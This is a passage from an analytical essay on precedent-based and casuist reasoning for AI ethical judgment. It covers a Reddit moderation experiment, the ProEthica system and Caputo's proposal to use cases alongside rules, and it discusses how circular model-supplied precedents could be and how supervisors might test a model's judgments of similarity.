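After choosing their precedents, people also gave their own verdict, which did not have to follow the precedents. In the four groups where precedents helped, the vote among the chosen precedents was significantly more accurate than verdicts from the rules, but people's free verdicts were not. Chen and Zhang conclude that precedents need to be binding, though they compared both kinds of verdict with the rules and did not report a direct test of one against the other.

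The participants had read the new comment and all fifteen precedents, yet a mechanical count of their separate judgments of likeness seems to have predicted the moderators' decisions better than their overall verdicts did. If the result holds up, it is a problem for the view that a verdict should come from looking at everything at once. It also suggests that people weren't simply choosing precedents to support a verdict they had already reached, because then the count would have agreed with their overall verdicts.

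The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe quarrels from their own lives and ask who was in the wrong. There, the free verdicts beat the rules by 20 points, while the vote gained only 3.3. Although this forum is the closest to the casuist's usual subject, the result is weak support for particularism, because the participants were predicting which comments the moderators had removed, not judging the quarrels, and there were only about thirty comments. Chen and Zhang suspect that the difference has to do with the moderators' leniency, even in ambiguous cases.

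A simple vote would be dangerous in the nursing home case. Chen and Zhang told the model to count a past decision as relevant if the past and current comments had some similarities. Suppose a library contains the Tuskegee study and fourteen approved studies of mealtimes. All fifteen have something in common with the plan to leave residents without help, so the vote is fourteen to one in favour. A casuist would let Tuskegee override the other fourteen. The vote passes the combination test because nobody rejudges the case, but it does so by treating every similarity as equally important.

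### How much did anyone need to see?

The experiment mainly supports the claim that precedents help someone who can see the whole of the new case. It gives less support to the claim that separate workers can divide the comparison among themselves, because Reddit comments are short and every person and every call to the model received the whole comment, rather than a summary or one of its features.

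The model's version did divide the work by precedent. Each call contained only the new comment and one of the fifteen precedents, and a fixed rule combined the answers. This is much like the step in the nursing-home tree where a separate worker considers each settled case. So it seems a comparison with fifteen precedents can be split into fifteen comparisons, at least when the items are short and the goal is to match past decisions.

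Even that conclusion is tentative, because the model answered fifteen questions when it used precedents and only one when it used rules. Pooling many answers can improve accuracy without any help from precedents. If a model were right 60 per cent of the time and gave fifteen independent answers, the majority would be right about 79 per cent of the time. Repeated answers from one model are far from independent, so the real benefit would be smaller. To separate the effects, an experiment would need to test a majority vote over fifteen answers based on the rules, and a single answer from a model that had read all fifteen precedents together. Chen and Zhang did not test the single answer because they could not fit all the precedents into one prompt, but current models could easily read fifteen comments at once.

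Chen and Zhang's detailed results show no consistent relation between the number of precedents retrieved and accuracy, although their abstract recommends retrieving more. Accuracy stopped improving after three to five precedents in r/Coronavirus and one of the toxicity groups, but was still rising at ten in r/Games. Results were unpredictable with only one or three precedents, because a small change in what the program retrieved could remove the only useful one.

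These figures are simulations. People marked precedents with all fifteen on the screen, and Chen and Zhang then discarded the more distant ones to see what a smaller set would have produced. Someone who saw only three precedents might have marked them differently, because people judge similarity differently when other items are in view, as Medin and colleagues found when students compared black with white and red. The simulation is sound for the model, because the model judged each precedent alone.

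So for simple questions, a few well-chosen precedents may be enough. But changing the number of precedents can't settle how much of the new case a worker needs.

### Engineers and their board

American engineers have a public body of settled cases, which the Australian doctors lacked. The National Society of Professional Engineers has a code of ethics and a board that publishes opinions on particular cases, and McLaren's SIROCCO drew on the opinions of such a board. The engineers also share a profession and accept the board's standing, which partly answers Wildes's objection.

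*Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) describes an early version of ProEthica. The system looks for precedents by the similarity of their wording and by a formal catalogue of professional concepts such as roles and obligations. A language model then writes an analysis in the order that law students learn (facts, issues, rules, analysis, conclusion), and the system checks the result against norms taken from the code.

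Rauch reports that the analyses fitted professional standards better than those of a language model working alone, but gives no figures. The comparison also couldn't show whether the precedents caused any improvement, since ProEthica adds the code, the catalogue and the checks at the same time. The system is meant to assist engineers, so a person who knows the whole case still makes the decision.

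### What cases can do for rules

Cases may be more useful as a supplement to rules than as a replacement for them. In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), Nicholas Caputo compares AI alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values, with the way courts give content to vague laws. He uses an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a town forbids vehicles in its park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it does not settle what to do about bicycles, pushchairs, or an ambulance coming for someone with a heart attack. Hart thought that words have a settled core and a disputed fringe, and that judges have to use discretion at the fringe. Each decision becomes a precedent, and after enough of them, people can judge a new case by where it falls among the old ones.

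AI developers have the same difficulty with words like "fair". Anthropic's Collective Constitution project let members of the public vote on principles for a model, but the model still interpreted those principles according to its training. Caputo suggests that when someone chooses a principle, a language model should generate examples of what that principle might require in different situations. The person would then mark the examples that match what they meant. Researchers could also look for people who chose different principles but agreed about the examples, as the commissioners did about research on children.

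This is a sensible use of cases, but nobody had tested it when Caputo wrote. He also doubts it would help with disputes that really are about higher values. Particularists have less reason to welcome it than supporters of AI oversight, because the cases explain a principle that still governs the judgment.

Developers could either train a model on such cases or let it look them up when it makes a decision. Looking them up makes oversight easier, because a supervisor can see which precedents led to a verdict and remove a bad one without retraining the model. Feng and colleagues add that the same library can serve many models.

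### When a model supplies both the cases and the likeness

Caputo objects that a model given written rules fills in the meaning of "fair" for itself. Cases are supposed to prevent this, because people state what fairness requires in each one. But someone must still decide which stored case a new one resembles. If the model decides, its unexamined idea of fairness can still affect the outcome through unexamined judgments about which cases are alike.

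How serious this is depends on who supplies what.

| Project | Who supplies the cases | Who supplies the verdicts | Who judges likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library of legal questions | Members of the public, then GPT-4 | Members of the public | Not yet decided |
| Reddit and toxicity experiment | Users of social media | Moderators and raters | Text embeddings, then people or GPT-4 Turbo |
| ProEthica | An engineering ethics board | The same board | Text similarity and a catalogue of concepts |
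| Caputo's proposal | A language model | Members of the public | Researchers |

People supply the verdicts in all four, so none of them is completely circular. But human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, and people will be tempted to let models provide those too. A tree that stores its own decisions as new paradigms would automatically rely on verdicts from models.

Suppose a model learned from a lot of writing by people who assumed that people with advanced dementia don't mind being hungry. It writes a case in which staff leave uneaten meals on residents' trays, and it judges this acceptable. Later, it judges that the mealtime study closely resembles that case. The case, the verdict and the judgment of likeness support one another, but all three come from the same assumption.

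Checks by similar models would not help much, because a checker that learned from the same human judgments would probably make the same mistakes.

The range of cases is a problem even if people provide every verdict. Caputo worries that a language model asked to illustrate a word will produce typical examples. For the word "vehicle", a library built this way would have many cars and few ambulances. People would agree with nearly all the verdicts, and the model would receive little correction on the unusual cases, where it most needs it.

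Human casuists are in a similar position, since they learn their paradigms and their sense of which cases are alike from the same upbringing. But they have had outside critics, such as Pascal, who thought the confessors' favourite distinctions were absurd. To get similar criticism, the people building a library could record objections alongside each verdict and ask people from other backgrounds to propose cases the model would not have written.

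Supervisors could also directly test how the model judges likeness. They could give the model and a group of people the same new cases, ask each separately which of two paradigms is nearer, and study the cases where the answers differ. Those cases would show where the model judges relevance differently from the people. Agreement would be less informative, because the model may have learned its mistakes from people like those in the group.
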